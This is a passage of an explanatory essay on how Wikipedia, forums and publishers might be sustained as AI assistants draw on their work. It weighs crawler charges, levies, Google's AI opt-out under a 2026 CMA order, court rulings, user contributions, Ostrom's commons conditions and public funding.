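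Money could help Wikipedia keep more of those who do register, although some effective methods cost almost nothing. In a field experiment on German Wikipedia, published in 2017, the economist Jana Gallus found that purely symbolic awards raised newcomer retention by about 20%. Hiring people to write the articles would be far more expensive. Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue would pay for 83 editors at $100,000 each, while tens of thousands of volunteers now edit regularly. Paid staff could check footnotes, but they would not be in a small town to notice that a bridge has closed.

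### Licenses and charges for crawlers

Publishers that own their text can sell AI companies a license to use it. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit about $60 million a year. Such deals go mainly to publishers whose text an AI company would miss or that can afford to sue, and a repair forum with 1,000 members is unlikely to meet either condition. The money also goes to the website's owner, which can annoy the people who wrote the text. When Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to supply its posts to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

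Charging crawlers for each page they copy could bring payments to smaller sites, because they wouldn't need to negotiate. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing this system in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare sends back the website's price. If the crawler accepts, it gets the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the website.

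At a price of a tenth of a cent per page, a forum with 20,000 old threads would earn only $20 each time a crawler copied the whole archive, which is not enough to keep a single expert answering questions. The same price still sounds like a strong reason for Anthropic to send more visitors. By the measurement that Henner cites, its crawlers fetched nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor the company sent back, so it would pay about $50 for each visitor.

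Websites can also state their terms in a file that crawlers read. Reddit, Yahoo and others backed a common format for this, Really Simple Licensing, in September 2025. A site can use it to ask for a fee for each crawl or for each answer that draws on its pages. Like the older files that sites use to ask crawlers to stay away, it works only if the crawler's operator complies or somebody can block the crawler. TollBit, which sells crawler charging services and so has an interest, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored such files in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% in late 2024. To avoid a block, an operator can disguise a crawler as a person or get the text from someone else's copy. An agent working in its user's browser is even harder to tell from a human visitor.

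Charges may also entrench the largest companies. An AI developer that copied most of the web before the charges began keeps what it has, while a new competitor has to pay. Libraries, archives and university researchers also have to pay unless websites exempt them.

### A levy on AI companies

A levy avoids the problem of disguised crawlers, because governments can collect it from a company's revenue however the company got its data. One precedent is Germany's levy on recording equipment, which manufacturers have paid since 1965 to cover the private copying that their products allow. *Mining the commons* proposes a "commons levy" on heavy AI use of Wikipedia. It suggests setting aside money from AI companies for under-resourced language editions, community governance and support for contributors, and capping the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one client or sector provides.

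A levy of 0.5% on companies with combined revenue of $20 billion would raise $100 million, about half of what the Foundation takes in each year. AI companies would resist it and would probably pass some of the cost on to subscribers. If the money were distributed according to use, most of it would go to popular sources, as with payments to maintainers. A fixed list of recipients would favor established organizations over whatever might replace them.

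The levy would also grow as people moved from Wikipedia to assistants. That would make it good protection against lost donations, but it would also give the Wikimedia Foundation less reason to win readers back.

### Refusing AI summaries without leaving search

A website can't enforce a charge on a crawler that it can't risk blocking. Google uses the same crawler for its ordinary results and its AI features, so a publisher that blocked it would disappear from Google's search results.

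On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers refuse AI use of their pages without leaving search. CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) allows publishers to withhold pages from training and from grounding, which is when an AI system consults web pages to write or check an answer. Google must not demote sites that refuse, and it must credit sources clearly and report how many people see and click on a publisher's links in AI features. The order covers anyone who makes content available on the web, including repair forums as well as newspapers.

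Google began testing a switch in Britain the same day, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), and made it available worldwide on August 31. Most of the order took effect on December 3, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers choose page by page. A single switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the summaries in Google's Discover feed. Many publishers wanted separate controls, but the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) found no convincing case for them at this stage.

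Few publishers seem to have used the switch. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns Trusted Reviews, in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Besides lacking data, publishers risk losing traffic. One site that did opt out estimated that AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks from Google, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). When a site opts out alone, Google can write the same overview from competitors' pages. The site then loses its links in the overview, which still draws readers away from its ordinary listing.

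If every suitable site refused to let Google use its pages, Google would have nothing to write the overview from. Based on Agarwal and Sen's figures, websites as a group could then get about 60% more clicks on searches that now trigger an overview. But if only one site stayed, it would get all the overview's links. This looks like a social dilemma among publishers, and an agreement to refuse together might break competition law. The right to refuse is worth most to a publisher with reporting that Google can't get elsewhere.

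On December 1, Google began to show website owners their clicks from AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear in these features daily get a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, saw a lower rate on most of the sites examined, but these were not a representative sample. Even a high rate would not show how many people would have clicked without an AI overview.

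The CMA expects the order to help publishers negotiate payment, and may take further measures if it doesn't. In its response, the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the rule important for publishers but expects the CMA's package as a whole to change search engines' market shares very little (KGI, 2026). The order burdens Google with some engineering and regular compliance reports. Readers could be hurt more if careful publishers withheld their content from the overviews while advertisers and content farms stayed, because the overviews would then rely on worse sources.

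European regulators have not yet decided whether Google's switch is enough. In July the European Commission, which is investigating Google's use of publishers' content, asked publishers whether they would use the switch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five groups of French publishers have since added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A French press association wants payment as well as a right to refuse, and has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

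In the United States, publishers have so far lost in court. On September 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed lawsuits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. The companies had argued that Google used its power in search to get content for its AI without paying. Mehta wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The publishers had not shown that they had an agreement with Google to exchange content for traffic, only that they expected one (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). They also had not shown that search and AI summaries are separate products that Google ties together, or clearly defined the market they accused Google of trying to monopolize, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*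 (久遠, 2026). American publishers can use Google's switch, but the ruling does not oblige Google to keep it.

Separate law governs copying pages to train AI. An EU directive of 2019 lets companies copy text for data mining unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form, so a site that does nothing has in effect agreed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its AI on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion. The case concerned books, and the judge did not decide whether a crawler may ignore a website's objection.

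### Assistants that give something back

Crediting sources is the easiest change to make to an assistant, and it helps people check an answer. But the studies of AI Overviews found that few people visit the sources. Google has recently made the links in its overviews more prominent. According to Abu-Fadel, David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers, told Digiday that Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors to keep them from refusing access or demanding payment.

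An assistant could do more for a forum by publishing the solutions it finds. When the owner of the broken dishwasher confirms that cleaning the filter worked, the assistant could draft a short post with the model, the error code and the solution, remove any personal details and ask the owner's permission to publish it. In the first forum example, the assistant is worth 3 + 7x. If everyone used the assistant and these posts were half as useful to it as a full forum, it would be worth 6.5 to each person instead of 3. The posts would have to be about 86% as useful as a full forum to match the 9 that members got from the forum.

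People will share their chats under some conditions. The Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, and by 2024 it had released a million of them. But many contained personal details, and a chat log is much harder to search than a forum thread. In a 2025 trial, OpenAI let users tick a box to make a shared chat visible to search engines. It soon removed the option because people had exposed private conversations, apparently by accident.

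A useful public store would also need people to check the posts, or it would fill up with plausible mistakes and leave its editors with a backlog like that of curl's maintainers. AI companies have a commercial reason to resist contributing, since their users' solved problems are valuable training data that competitors can't see. A law could require them to share this data, but users might then tell their assistants less.

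Asking users to contribute costs little, and it has worked on other sites. On the film site MovieLens, Yan Chen and colleagues told members how many films the median member had rated. Those below the median then rated more than six times as many films a month. Rating a film takes seconds, but Wikimedia tested a more demanding request, prompting newcomers to add a source for what they had just written. Those who saw the prompt were more than twice as likely to add new, sourced text that other editors left in place. Neither test involved an assistant, but an assistant that quotes an old Wikipedia paragraph could ask whether the user knows of anything newer. People would switch to another assistant if it asked too often.

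### Wikipedia and Ostrom's conditions

Some communities have shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels for centuries without ruining them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared such cases with failed ones in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Wikipedia's editors meet most of these conditions, but this kind of self-governance works much less well for the AI companies that copy their work.

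| Ostrom's condition | Among editors | For AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Mostly holds: anyone can edit, but permissions and blocks limit what each person can do | Fails: anyone may copy the articles |
| Rules that fit local conditions and balance costs with benefits | Holds: each language edition adapts its own rules | Mostly fails: companies can take a great deal and pay nothing |
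| Users help make the rules | Holds | Fails: the Foundation negotiates with companies, and editors have little part in it |
| Monitoring | Holds: every edit is public | Partly holds: some crawlers pose as people |
| Penalties that start small | Holds: warnings, then blocks | Partly holds: the Foundation can slow a crawler, but its operator can disguise it |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Holds: discussion pages and elected arbitrators | Mostly fails: private negotiation or a lawsuit |
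| Freedom to organize | Holds in most democracies, but some governments have imprisoned editors | Holds |
| Small groups within larger ones | Holds: language editions, national associations and the Foundation | Fails |

The comparison has limits because articles, unlike fish, aren't used up when people take them. AI companies can, however, use up server capacity and editors' time, and divert readers who might become editors. The Foundation could therefore set clear boundaries by limiting only high-volume access to its servers, as it has begun to do, while leaving the articles free.

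Someone who takes too much water from a village channel has to face the neighbors, and may need their help next year. An AI company has no such ties to Wikipedia's editors. It needs accurate articles, but it would rather have its competitors pay for them. Suppose six companies would each gain $5 million a year from better articles in small languages, and the improvements would cost $12 million a year. If each company paid $2 million, together they would come out $18 million ahead. But any one of them could refuse to pay and still copy the improved articles if the other five made up the difference.

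Six companies can negotiate much more easily than millions of readers, so a collective contract is conceivable. It could meet more of Ostrom's conditions by requiring the companies to identify their crawlers and report how they use the articles, with slower access as the first penalty for breaking the rules. Elected editors could see the terms and vote on them, which would address the worry in *Mining the commons* about opaque deals made without community oversight. Companies would object to revealing how they use the data, and editors might fear that paying customers would eventually want a say over articles about themselves. Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a discussion among Wikimedians and outside experts, recommends that Wikimedia work with libraries, media and open-source AI projects to influence standards. A larger group would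 have more bargaining power but find it harder to agree.

### Public money

Governments could pay for shared knowledge with taxes, as they do for libraries. They could fund the sources, for example with grants for encyclopedia articles in small languages, or they could build a public assistant. Switzerland has taken a step toward a public assistant. In September 2025, two of its universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open AI model that anyone can use and adapt. Its developers did not train it on pages from websites that had refused AI crawlers, even pages copied before the refusal.

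A public assistant would not need to steer people toward advertisers or keep solved problems secret from competitors. But unless its operators published the answers, it would draw questions away from forums as ChatGPT does. It would need expensive computers and regular retraining, and if it fell far behind commercial assistants, few people would use it. Grants to Wikipedia would cost much less, though editors might resist them because a government that pays for articles can threaten to stop paying when it dislikes one.

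Public funding could also keep an obsolete system running. If a government had paid Stack Overflow for every question since 2022, the site would look more active today, but some programmers would be waiting a day for an answer an assistant can give in seconds. A government could instead pay for results that matter to users, such as a tested public answer to a new software fault or the correction of a serious error in an encyclopedia article. Forums, encyclopedias and AI developers could all compete for that money, so a better replacement for an existing system would also receive funding.
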